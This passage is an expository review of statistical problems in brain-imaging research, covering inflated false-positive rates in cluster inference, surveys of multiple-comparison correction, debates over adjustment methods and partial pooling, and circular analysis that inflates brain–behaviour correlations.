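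It is reasonable to worry about missed effects, but whether they are harder to correct than false positives depends on how researchers publish. If they share the whole statistical map, including the voxels below the threshold, a meta-analysis can recover a weak effect that wasn't significant in any single study. False positives aren't automatically corrected either. Yeung points out that researchers often choose regions for a new study from earlier significant results, and that in one survey of a common type of brain-imaging meta-analysis, only 30.3% included at least the recommended 17 experiments.

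Lieberman and Cunningham also reported that, in their simulations, the rule was about as strict as a false discovery rate of 0.05, but this cannot hold in general. With an FDR limit of 0.05, at least 95% of pure-noise scans show no activity, whereas the lenient rule can produce false clusters in nearly all of them. Their simulated voxels measured 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm, and they smoothed with a 6 mm filter, so ten voxels occupied 613 cubic millimetres, nearly three times the volume of a resel with 6 mm sides. In a study with 2 mm voxels and an 8 mm filter, ten voxels occupy 80 cubic millimetres, less than a sixth of a resel, which makes the ten-voxel minimum 18 times smaller relative to the clusters that noise forms.

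Researchers who cited the 2009 paper mostly ignored these conditions. Yeung examined 225 original articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited it and found that 152 did so to justify a statistical threshold. Only 30 of those used one of the two recommended thresholds. Another 44 used a properly corrected threshold, so it is unclear why they cited the paper. The remaining 78 used other uncorrected combinations, most often p < 0.001 with ten or fifty voxels, and 51 of them gave no reason for the change.

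Excluding the 44 papers with a proper correction leaves 108. One of these had the same voxel size as the simulation, or two with generous rounding, and 26 used a 6 mm filter. None matched the recommended threshold, the voxel size and the filter together. Some of the 78 chose stricter cutoffs than the default, so the mismatch does not show that their findings are false, but it does mean that they could not determine their error rate from the simulation. Yeung looked only at papers that cited the 2009 article, so the numbers describe how people used that article rather than brain imaging as a whole.

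### Resting brains and imaginary tasks

Unlike the ten-voxel rule, cluster inference comes with a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate. Two dead salmon were too few to test that guarantee. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested it in *Cluster failure* with public scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. They ran about three million group analyses, treating the scans as if the volunteers had been performing a task.

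Nobody performed a task, so the signal should not consistently follow the timing of an imaginary one. Two groups formed by randomly splitting healthy people of similar age should not differ either. Every significant result is therefore a false positive, and the share of analyses with at least one is a direct estimate of the family-wise error rate.

An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), used 396 of these people, half scanned in Beijing and half in Cambridge. The imaginary tasks ranged from events lasting a few seconds to blocks of 30 seconds. The analysts smoothed the scans with filters of 4 to 10 mm, used 20 or 40 people in each analysis, and either compared two groups or tested one group against zero. They ran every combination 1,000 times in SPM, FSL and AFNI, and again with a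 permutation test. If the true error rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 independent analyses should usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The table compares the results with the intended 5%. The parametric methods rely on a formula or on simulated noise instead of shuffling the data.

| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Parametric, single voxels | 5% or less, often well below |
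| Parametric, clusters at 0.01 | up to 60% in the 2015 version and 70% in the final paper |
| Parametric, clusters at 0.001 | sometimes close to 5%, but nearly always above it |
| Fixed rule, p < 0.001 and 80 cubic millimetres | 50% to 90% |
| Permutation, comparing two groups | about 5% |
| Permutation, one group against zero | about 5% in some settings and higher in others |

One parametric method, FSL's FLAME1 option, seemed to avoid the problem. Its cluster error rate was often below 5%, even at the 0.01 threshold. FLAME1 estimates how much the true response varies between people, and this estimate cannot be negative. In resting scans, the true response to an imaginary task is zero for everyone, so any error makes the estimate too high and the test statistic too small. This protection disappears when people respond to a real task. *Cluster failure revisited* reports that FLAME1 had the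 same error rate as FSL's ordinary method when the researchers compared groups that had performed the same real task.

The choice of method could also substantially change published results from task studies. Eklund and colleagues reanalysed four public datasets, including studies of rhyming and gambling, with both random field theory and permutation. In a word and object task, one cluster had a corrected p-value of 0.018 under random field theory and 0.249 under permutation. At a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, the permutation p-value for a cluster of 400 voxels was typically 10 to 100 times larger than the parametric one. Nobody knows which of these clusters reflect real activity, but the comparison shows that the problem was not confined to resting scans.

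#### Noise with a long reach

Random field theory worked acceptably for single voxels but poorly for clusters because cluster size depends on two further properties of the noise. The first is how the correlation between voxels fades with distance. The theory assumes a bell-shaped curve, which is what an analyst gets by smoothing pure random noise. Eklund and colleagues found that the measured correlation followed this curve closely over short distances but stayed above it over long ones. Real noise therefore forms wide clusters more often than the theory predicts. The long-range correlation has little effect at a threshold of 0.001, because most noise clusters are small, but a large effect at 0.01, because they are wider.

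The theory also assumes that the noise is equally smooth everywhere. In the resting scans, smoothness varied by region, and false clusters were most common where the noise was smoothest. They appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain towards the back, and least often in white matter. A single size cutoff for the whole brain is too low for the smooth regions.

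For 15 years, AFNI also had an error in 3dClustSim, its program for simulating noise. When the program smoothed its artificial noise, the values faded near the edges of the volume, so clusters rarely formed there. In effect, it corrected for a smaller volume than the analyst had searched. AFNI's developers fixed the error in May 2015, which raised the cluster size cutoff by 15% in one example. The fix could not solve the wider problem, because SPM and FSL, which did not use 3dClustSim, also produced too many false clusters.

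### How many papers the problem affected

The published paper originally implied that the problem cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number of all papers that mentioned fMRI in their title or abstract. Newspapers repeated the figure. Thomas Nichols, one of the three researchers, wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that he regretted the figure. The three asked the journal to replace it with "a number of fMRI studies" and to add a reference to weakly significant results. The journal first declined, on the grounds that the change corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed.

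Nichols also estimated the true number of affected papers. He started with 40,000 papers and multiplied by the share that contained original data (80%), the share of those that corrected for multiple tests (59%), the share of corrected studies that used clusters (79%) and the share of cluster studies with a threshold of 0.01 or looser (24%). The result is about 3,600 papers, or 9% of the total. He called the estimate rough and ready because the percentages came from small samples of the literature. Two years later, the same researchers estimated that about 2,500 out of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic setting.

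Neither number is a count of false findings, because a strong effect will remain significant even if its p-value was too small by a factor of ten. The studies at risk are those whose clusters barely passed the threshold.

### Objections and new tests

Flandin and Friston, who work on SPM, replied that specialists already knew about the failure and that it did not discredit random field theory. The formula for cluster sizes is approximate and accurate only at high thresholds (small p-values), so a threshold of p = 0.01 violates its assumptions. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that the threshold is probably too low if clusters contain more than one peak. To show that the theory works when analysts use it properly, they reran the comparison of two groups of ten people from Beijing at p = 0.001 and found acceptable error rates.

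Flandin and Friston are right that the threshold explains most of the failure, but the software's users were less familiar with the failure than its developers were. FSL used a threshold of 0.01 by default, and about 65% of the FSL studies in one review used it. Flandin and Friston also changed the voxel size. They used 3 mm voxels, which are closer to the resolution of the original scans, while Eklund and colleagues had resampled the scans to 2 mm, the default in SPM and FSL.

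Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, showed that SPM's corrected p-values fell systematically as scans were resampled to smaller voxels, even though resampling only interpolates between existing measurements and should make almost no difference. They took resting scans of 47 people, measured at 3 × 3 × 4 mm, added imaginary tasks and resampled the scans to voxels as small as 1 mm. For a randomly chosen cluster from each person, the corrected p-value fell on average to less than half its original value. The group analysis showed the same trend.

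Mueller and colleagues found that the software's estimate of smoothness fell too, which makes large noise clusters seem rarer than they are. In the 32,000-voxel example, a 10% underestimate of smoothness reduces the size cutoff by about a fifth. Mueller and colleagues did not measure how often whole analyses gave a false positive, so the size of the effect on error rates is uncertain. Even so, a researcher could resample a scan until a cluster became significant. The good result at 3 mm also may not hold at the default setting.

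Critics also argued that the events in the imaginary tasks came too close together, and Flandin and Friston objected to using the same timing for everyone. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund and colleagues therefore tried two new designs, each with two imaginary tasks and rests of 11 to 13 seconds in the Beijing scans. In one design, they also randomised the order and timing for each person. The error rates did not fall, and if anything, randomising the timing made them slightly worse. This largely rules out shared timing as the explanation for the parametric failures.

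Artefacts still distorted the permutation test of one group against zero, especially in scans from Oulu in Finland, which had the largest voxels. In several of those scans, false activity appeared near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. The researchers then used ICA FIX, a program that separates a scan into components and removes those it classifies as noise. The Beijing scans had come close to a 5% false-positive rate even without cleaning. The Cambridge scans reached 5% after cleaning and the use of a two-sided test, which detects decreases in signal as well as increases. For Oulu, the researchers also had to retrain the program on examples from that site.

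Cleaning the data did not fix FSL's ordinary parametric method, and a stricter significance level did not help much either. Lowering the permitted family-wise error rate from 5% to 1% should have removed four-fifths of the false positives, but it removed less than a third in 18,000 one-group analyses with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001. This happened because the parametric formula is least accurate for the largest clusters.

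### Settings that keep the promised error rate

For single voxels, random field theory keeps the error rate at or below 5% but reduces power. For clusters, permutation is the safest choice. It controls the error rate in two-group comparisons at either threshold, and in one-group tests when the analyst has removed artefacts well enough. Artefact removal has been shown to work on only three sets of scans, one of which needed special training, so a new scanner could require more work.

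Parametric cluster inference with a cluster-forming threshold of 0.001 is harder to judge. Flandin and Friston found it acceptable in their comparison of two groups, but across a wider range of tests its error rate was usually above 5%, and it was higher for one-group tests. A researcher who uses it should treat a corrected p-value near 0.05 as weaker evidence than it appears. At a threshold of 0.01, the parametric methods do not hold the error rate to 5%. Requiring clusters of at least ten voxels does not control the error rate at any set level, and at p < 0.001 this rule produced false clusters in at least half of the tests with most of the software.

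For older studies, *Cluster failure revisited* recommends great scepticism towards clusters that were defined at the 0.01 threshold and only just reached significance, and the greatest scepticism towards uncorrected findings. Large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 could survive a better analysis. In most cases nobody can check, because the original researchers did not archive their data.

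## How many published studies corrected, and the case against strict correction

Uncorrected findings deserve the most scepticism, and they were common when Bennett analysed the salmon. For their 2010 paper, Bennett and colleagues examined the 2008 articles in five journals that fitted a general linear model to fMRI data. Of these 490 studies, 347 (about 71%) had corrected for multiple comparisons: 193 of 260 in *NeuroImage*, 54 of 80 in *Cerebral Cortex*, 43 of 57 in *Human Brain Mapping*, 42 of 68 in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* and 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one poster session of a neuroscience conference, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected.

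The other 143 articles were not necessarily wrong. A strong response would pass a corrected threshold even if the researcher never applied one. Bennett and colleagues wrote only that an unknown number of the uncorrected results might be false positives. Nichols and Hayasaka had earlier applied family-wise corrections to 11 brain-imaging studies, and three of them had no significant voxels left. Those three may still have contained real effects that were too weak to pass the corrected threshold.

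### Later surveys

In *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, Yeung (2018) compared papers from 2017 with three earlier surveys by Carp (2012), Woo and colleagues (2014), and Guo, Parlar and colleagues (2014). The survey by Guo, Parlar and colleagues was *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*.

| Survey | Papers from | Where the papers came from | Papers | Uncorrected |
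|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 2008 | five journals | 490 | 29% |
| Carp | 2007–2012 | random selection of fMRI papers | 241 | 41% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2010–2011 | random selection of clinical studies in six leading journals | 100 | 19% |
| Woo and colleagues | 2010–2011 | seven leading journals | 814 | 6% |
| Yeung | 2017 | database search, 125 journals | 388 | 4.4% |

The last column shows uncorrected papers becoming much less common within a decade, but some of that decline may reflect differences in how the surveys were done. Guo and Woo surveyed the same two years, yet Guo found that 19% of papers were uncorrected and Woo found 6%. If the true share in Guo's population had been 6%, a random sample of 100 papers would contain 19 or more uncorrected ones less than once in ten thousand times. The gap must come from which papers they chose or how they classified them.

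The two surveys covered different kinds of papers. Guo and colleagues included only studies of people who had a disease or were at risk of one, and 58 of their 100 papers came from *NeuroImage*. Carp's sample contained few clinical studies and was not limited to leading journals.

The rules for classifying papers differed too. When a paper used several thresholds in its main analyses, Yeung recorded the strictest, a rule credited to Woo and colleagues. Bennett and colleagues had complained that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results. Under Yeung's rule, a paper that corrected only some comparisons can count as corrected. Guo and colleagues counted as corrected 13 papers that never named their correction method.

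Woo's and Yeung's surveys are the most alike, and the difference between 6% and 4.4% is small enough to be chance. But Yeung's survey covered a much wider range of journals. If leading journals are stricter than the rest, the similar figure suggests that the rest had caught up by 2017.

A corrected paper can still have too many false positives. In Yeung's survey, 270 of the 388 papers tested clusters. Of these, 121 used a cluster-defining threshold looser than 0.001, which makes the usual formulas unreliable, and another 21 did not report one. Together, these 142 papers are 37% of all the papers surveyed, compared with the 4.4% that made no correction.

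There seems to be no newer survey of the whole field. Yeung's 2024 study of papers citing Lieberman and Cunningham still used the 2017 figure as the estimate for fMRI in general. Among narrower counts, *Structural magnetic resonance imaging in dystonia*, a review of brain-anatomy studies of one movement disorder, lists 11 studies with no documented correction, but a count from one specialty is weak evidence about the others.

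### How much credit the salmon deserves

About 71% of the 2008 articles had corrected for multiple comparisons before the salmon study became public. Every major software package already included a correction. In guidelines published in April 2008, Poldrack and colleagues had also told authors always to describe the multiple testing problem and account for it. Authors who used an uncorrected threshold were to state clearly that they had "unquantified control of family-wise error".

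Guidelines alone may not change much. Guo and colleagues turned the guidelines into a checklist of 83 items, and the median paper in their sample reported only 51% of them. According to The Psychologist, Carp blamed the norms of the field rather than dishonesty and wanted standard reporting rules like those for clinical trials.

In 2016, *NeuroImage: Clinical* announced that it would not consider submissions that drew inferences from uncorrected p-values. An editorial that year in *Biological Psychiatry: Cognitive Neuroscience and Neuroimaging* allowed looser thresholds in studies that did not aim to locate effects precisely, because studies with fewer than 50 people per group usually have limited statistical power.

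The journal rules came later, so they cannot explain Woo's low figure for 2010 and 2011. The salmon study could have contributed, but so could the guidelines, and many of the papers from those years were probably under way before the salmon poster appeared. None of the surveys asked researchers why they corrected. The salmon study probably helped by giving teachers and reviewers a memorable example, but nobody has measured how much.

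### Lost power

The most practical objection to strict correction is that it requires larger samples. In a search of 60,000 voxels, Bonferroni requires a z-score of about 4.8, compared with 3.1 for an uncorrected threshold of 0.001. For 80% power, the average z-score of a real effect must exceed the cutoff by 0.84, and that average grows with the square root of the number of people. The corrected study therefore needs (5.63/3.93)², or about twice, as many people. The median sample in Yeung's survey was 33, so a typical study would need about 68 people to detect the same effect equally often, which may be impossible for a rare disease.

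Bennett and colleagues suspected that the real reason researchers left out the correction was that they did not want to put their results at risk. They argued that lost power is a reason to pick a better correction, such as one that accounts for the image's smoothness or limits the false discovery rate. They also accepted a lenient threshold when a researcher uses one half of the data to choose a region and the other half to test it.

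This answers most of the objection, but a better correction recovers only part of the lost power, and splitting the data leaves fewer measurements for the final test. However, the uncorrected study gets its extra power by accepting an average of about 60 chance hits instead of 0.05. With a small sample, the researcher can rarely tell which significant voxels are real.

### Which tests belong together

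Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, with p = 0.01. If the researchers ran only that test, the result is significant at 0.05. If they also tested five other outcomes, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0083 and the result is not significant, although the blood pressure readings are the same. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* calls this dependence on the other tests the method's main weakness. A correction could also cover tests from more than one trial, but nobody corrects for all the tests in a journal or in a scientist's career, and no theorem determines which tests to include.

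Defenders of correction can reply that the other tests matter when they affect which result the reader sees. The other five outcomes have no bearing on a blood pressure result that the researchers had planned to report regardless, but if they report it because it had the smallest of six p-values, a reader needs to know how small the smallest of six tends to be by chance. Brain maps almost always involve this kind of selection, since voxels are coloured only if they pass the threshold, so the natural family is every voxel that could have been coloured. Some choices remain arbitrary, such as whether five comparisons in one study form one family or five, but researchers can at least settle those before looking at the data.

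*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* recommends describing which tests the researchers ran and why. This works well for six outcomes, because a reader can weigh one success against five failures. For 60,000 voxels, the reader needs a calculation, but it is enough to multiply the p-value by the number of tests, which gives the expected number of chance hits. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) reports these products without capping them at 1. In its comparison of a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics, a p-value of 0.35 becomes 3.5. Readers still need to know how many tests are in the family, but they don't have to accept a particular cutoff.

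### Rothman's case against any adjustment

Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, rejected adjustment altogether. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) argued that adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for anything scientists observe. In his view, this idea undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. Adjusting also makes researchers miss more real associations. He concluded that leaving results unadjusted leads to fewer errors of interpretation when the data are "not random numbers but actual observations on nature", and that scientists should not penalise themselves for exploring leads that may turn out to be wrong.

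Frane disputes the claim that adjustment is relevant only to the universal null hypothesis, which states that none of the effects are real. Critics had compared adjustment to telling a doctor who ordered 20 laboratory tests that some results were abnormal, without saying which. Frane answers that this describes a single test of all the hypotheses together. Bonferroni correction tests each hypothesis separately, and it limits the chance of any false positive even if many of the effects are real.

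The salmon study also poses a problem for Rothman's distinction between random numbers and observations of nature. The data were real measurements of a fish, but chance was still the right explanation for their match with the photographs. Nature can follow regular laws even when most of the relationships a researcher tests do not exist.

Whether unadjusted results lead to fewer errors depends on how many of the tested effects are real. In the earlier gene example, 86% of the uncorrected findings were false when real links were rare, but only 20% were false when they were common. When an epidemiologist tests a few well-motivated exposures, real effects may be common, and in that case Rothman's advice is reasonable. Real effects are rarer in a search of the whole brain for a small responsive region.

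His point about leads is easier to accept, because a lead need not be a claim. Savitz and Olshan (1998) argue in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* that the problem arises only in hypothesis testing, which they think researchers should use infrequently. A table of estimates with their uncertainties needs no correction if nobody presents the largest ones as discoveries. Researchers who threshold a brain map are presenting the largest ones as discoveries, so they cannot use this defence.

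### Partial pooling

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, a 2009 preprint published in a journal in 2012, Gelman, Hill and Yajima propose changing the estimates instead of the significance threshold. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign wrong, such as calling a harmful treatment helpful, or badly misjudging its size.

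Their remedy is a multilevel model, which treats the true effects in different groups as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Let y be the raw estimate for one group and s its standard error. Let μ be the average effect across groups and σ the standard deviation of the true effects. The model's estimate for the group is

μ + w × (y − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

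The weight w is the share of the group's deviation from the average that the model keeps. It is close to 1 when the estimate is precise or the groups truly differ a lot, and close to 0 when the estimate is noisy or the groups are alike. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between treating every group separately and assuming they all have the same effect.

Gelman and colleagues apply it to experiments on coaching for the SAT, a college admission test, in eight New Jersey high schools. The next table shows the calculation for four of the schools, with μ = 8 points and σ = 5. The last column gives the published results from the full model, which averages over plausible values of μ and σ instead of fixing them.

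| School | Raw effect | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled effect | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 0.10 | 10 | 11 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 0.09 | 7 | 6 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 0.24 | 6 | 5 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |

School A looked far better than school G in the raw data, but they are level in the model because A's estimate was noisier. The gap between A and C shrinks from 31 points to 3. Someone who reports only the best school would claim 28 points from the raw data and about 10 from the model, so the model removes most of the exaggeration from picking the largest result.

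Pooling also makes it harder for differences to reach significance. For two groups with the same standard error s, it multiplies the z-score of their difference by √w. If s is 10 and σ is 5, that factor is 0.45, and the raw z-score must reach 4.4 before the pooled one reaches 1.96. If σ is 20, a raw z-score of 2.2 is enough. Bonferroni correction for all 28 comparisons between eight schools would require 3.1, whatever σ is. Because the pooling formula does not include the number of comparisons, the dispute over which tests form a family largely goes away.

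To check this, Gelman and colleagues simulated the eight schools 1,000 times with σ = 5. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%.

Their simulations show a considerable loss of power, although they write that their approach does not reduce power the way many traditional corrections do. When they raised σ to 10, 12% of the differences were significant in uncorrected tests, and 86% of those had the right sign. With the model, 3% were significant, and 96% of those had the right sign. The model therefore yielded fewer than a third as many significant differences with the right sign. They acknowledge that making comparisons more reliable means claiming fewer differences. Their evidence for greater power comes from test scores in US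 states, where the true differences were large and the model supported more claims than a false discovery rate correction.

A defender of correction can also object to the assumption that all effects come from a common distribution. Gelman and colleagues concede that their method depends more heavily on the model. Suppose 1% of voxels have a true effect of five standard errors and the rest have none. Fitting one bell curve to all of them gives a σ of about half a standard error and shrinks a raw estimate of 5 to about 1, which badly underestimates the only real activity in the brain. A distribution with heavier tails would do better, but the analyst has to know to choose it.

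Gelman and colleagues think the classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" for a study of 2,000 people which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters than everyone else (52% compared with 44%, p = 0.015). Real differences in sex ratio are usually below one percentage point, so the null hypothesis is nearly true. Gelman and colleagues counted 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made, which lowers the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0025. They also say limiting the false discovery rate may suit genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A brain map in which only a small region responds resembles both cases more than it resembles eight schools with similar coaching.

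### Showing what falls below the threshold

Taylor and colleagues keep the correction but object to hiding everything that fails it. In *Go Figure*, they recommend "transparent thresholding", in which regions that pass the corrected threshold appear in full colour with an outline, and the other voxels appear in colours that fade as the statistic gets weaker. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature Methods* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). In 2008, Poldrack and colleagues had already encouraged authors to share maps without a threshold, and Misic (2025) makes a similar case in *The splendour of unthresholded brain maps*.

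In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, from a study of attention, the conventional map of one slice showed a significant cluster only on the right side of the brain, so the activity seemed one-sided. The faded map showed a similar but weaker response on the left. They then constructed images with very different activity, including one that looked like an artefact, and all of them produced the same conventional map.

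They also removed people one at a time from a group of 47. Dropping a single person cut the number of significant clusters by 25% in one case and raised it by 18% in another, and one cluster vanished and then came back. The faded maps barely changed. This shows that a hard cutoff exaggerates small differences, but it is weak evidence that the faded patterns would replicate, because the groups they compared shared most of their members.

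Researchers had raised several concerns, which Taylor and colleagues answer:

- Weak results might let in false positives. They reply that the outlined regions are exactly the same as before, and that hiding a cluster because its family-wise error rate is 5.01% is arbitrary.
- A shared threshold might make studies easier to compare. They reply that the same threshold means different things in studies with different scanners and numbers of people.
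- Authors could put the full map in a public archive instead. Taylor and colleagues support archiving but point out that not every reader will take the time and effort to look at the archived map.
- Surgeons and other clinicians may need definite regions. They answer that a clinician can still derive a yes-or-no map from the faded one, and should make that decision with the evidence in view.
- The paper could become too long. They reply that authors need not discuss every faint patch, only those of particular interest from earlier research.

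The last answer should worry defenders of correction, because faint patches cover much of any noisy map, including the second salmon's, and the brain-imaging literature is so large that many locations can seem interesting. An author who looks through the faint patches for one that matches an earlier paper is running a new search without any threshold. Taylor and colleagues expect their method to reduce the temptation to adjust an analysis until something passes the threshold, but they did not test how authors or readers behave when they see faded maps.

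## Choosing the data or the analysis after seeing results

A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests that the analyst enters into it. Correcting one map for its 60,000 voxels does not account for four other maps that the analyst made with different settings and discarded. Suppose each of the five maps has a family-wise error rate of 5% and the analyst publishes whichever one shows activity. By the union bound, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 25%, although the paper reports 5%. The correction also does not cover an analyst's search through the faint patches of a map for a familiar location.

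In circular analysis, a researcher selects the voxels that show an effect and then measures the size of that effect in the same data. In flexible analysis, the data influence which test the researcher runs, so a paper may report only one test even though the researcher would have run any of many others if the data had looked different.

### Measuring an effect where it looks largest

In 2003, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people while other players excluded them from a game. The distress the 13 reported afterwards correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain. Taken literally, this correlation means that activity in one small region accounted for 77% of the variation in distress between people (0.88² = 0.77).

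Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) showed in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* how random numbers can produce high correlations. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each with ten people, 10,000 voxels and one trait score per person. All the data were independent noise, so every true correlation was zero. In each experiment, they correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01, and correlated the average activity of those voxels with the trait. The final correlation was very high, and the scatter plot looked convincing.

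With ten people, a correlation must be at least 0.72 to pass a one-sided test at 0.01. About 100 of the 10,000 voxels pass by chance, with an average correlation of about 0.78. Averaging these voxels' activity raises the correlation with the trait to more than 0.99. The part of their activity that follows the trait is similar in all of them, because the researcher chose them for it, while the rest differs from voxel to voxel and mostly cancels out. Neighbouring voxels in a real scan share noise, so less of it cancels, but the average's correlation still cannot fall below 0.72.

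Choosing data after seeing the results can also produce strong correlations outside brain imaging. Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks and securities, kept those that correlated most strongly, and got a correlation of −0.87.

### The reliability ceiling and the survey of authors

The published correlations also looked too high on other grounds. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe:

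expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the brain measure)

Vul and colleagues estimate reliability at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give 0.74).

A fair objection, made in slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, is that fMRI becomes more reliable with more data per person and that some trait scores have reliabilities above 0.8. Vul and colleagues cite reliabilities as high as 0.94 for a personality subscale and 0.93 for a brain measure, which would raise the ceiling to 0.93. The ceiling also applies to the average over many studies, so a single study can exceed it by chance. With 12 people and an expected correlation of 0.75, about one study in 15 would find a correlation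 above 0.9. A single high correlation therefore proves little, but chance doesn't explain why high correlations would be concentrated in studies that used one particular method.

Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and traits, and asked the authors which methods they had used. Of the 53 who replied, 28 (53%) had used a circular analysis, selecting voxels by their correlation with the trait and then reporting the correlation from the same data. Critics pointed out that an early version of the paper had missed 54 correlations. Vul and colleagues added all but 35, whose relevance they disputed. Even counting those 35, circular analyses produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74.

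Circular selection can also create apparent differences between groups. A 2006 study by Takahashi and colleagues reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another region, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so only the values near zero were unbiased. The results are not strong evidence that jealousy works differently in the two sexes, because random data could have given the same pattern.

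### The criticised researchers reply

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, denied that the studies had drawn conclusions in two steps. They argued that a whole-brain regression tests every voxel once, and that researchers then apply a correction for multiple comparisons to determine where a correlation exists. In their view, the published correlations are only the p-values in another form, and the scatter plots show that no outlier is responsible for them. They accepted that the correlations were too high, though perhaps by less than Vul and colleagues feared.

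In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations”* (2009), Vul and colleagues answered that researchers had interpreted the values as measures of strength. In a 2005 paper, for instance, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute wrote that brain activity explained "nearly five times the variance" that a questionnaire did (74% compared with 16%). Only the first figure came from a circular analysis, so the comparison was unfair. Vul and colleagues have the better case on this point, because nobody would compare the two percentages unless they took both as estimates of strength.

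Lieberman and colleagues also suggested that the unbiased correlations in the survey were too low. Researchers often choose voxels by their average response. This favours voxels where people differ little, and a narrow range of values weakens a correlation. Vul and colleagues compared these correlations with those from studies that had chosen regions by anatomy alone, which avoids the problem, and found no difference.

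As Lieberman and colleagues said, whether a study has found any correlation at all depends on its correction for multiple comparisons, and some studies got the correction wrong. The 2003 rejection study used p < 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum and reported a false-positive rate below one in a million per voxel. Vul and colleagues simulated those settings, found a rate of about one in 500, and calculated that the study needed clusters of at least 41 voxels. They suspected that the reported rate came from misreading a table made for a single flat slice of the brain. They still thought that most of the surveyed studies had corrected properly and found correlations that were real but weaker than reported.

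There is little direct evidence of how much weaker the correlations become when researchers measure them in separate data. When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of only one such reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56 and the share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%.

#### Small samples and strict thresholds

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this more to small samples combined with strict thresholds than to circularity. The table gives the smallest correlation that can pass a one-sided test.

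| People | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | Bonferroni, 60,000 voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 18 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

If a study of 18 people uses a Bonferroni correction, a voxel with a true correlation of 0.4 can appear in the paper only if its measured correlation is 0.88 or higher. A stricter correction therefore reduces the number of false positives but exaggerates the surviving correlations more.

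The survey supports Yarkoni's explanation. The average sample was 12 people in the studies that reported correlations of 0.8, compared with 18 in the whole survey. Vul and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported higher correlations whether or not the analysis was circular. This is probably because a correlation in a small study must be large to reach significance, even without a circular analysis, and journals tend to publish significant results. Yarkoni's explanation adds to theirs, because the threshold inflates a correlation only when researchers report the value that passed it.

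### Why correction does not solve circularity

In the salmon paper, Bennett and colleagues treat circular analysis and multiple comparisons as separate problems. Multiple comparisons affect how many of the selected voxels are false positives, while circular analysis affects how large the effect appears in those voxels, false positives or not. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, likewise conclude that a proper correction can establish that a correlation is not zero but leaves its reported size "radically inflated".

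In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how choosing data after seeing results can produce a false finding. They simulated a region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a cluster correction that held the family-wise error rate to 0.05, then tested whether the selected voxels responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations. Noise had raised the measured response to A in some voxels at the edge of the region, pushing them over the selection threshold, and the second test used the same noisy data.

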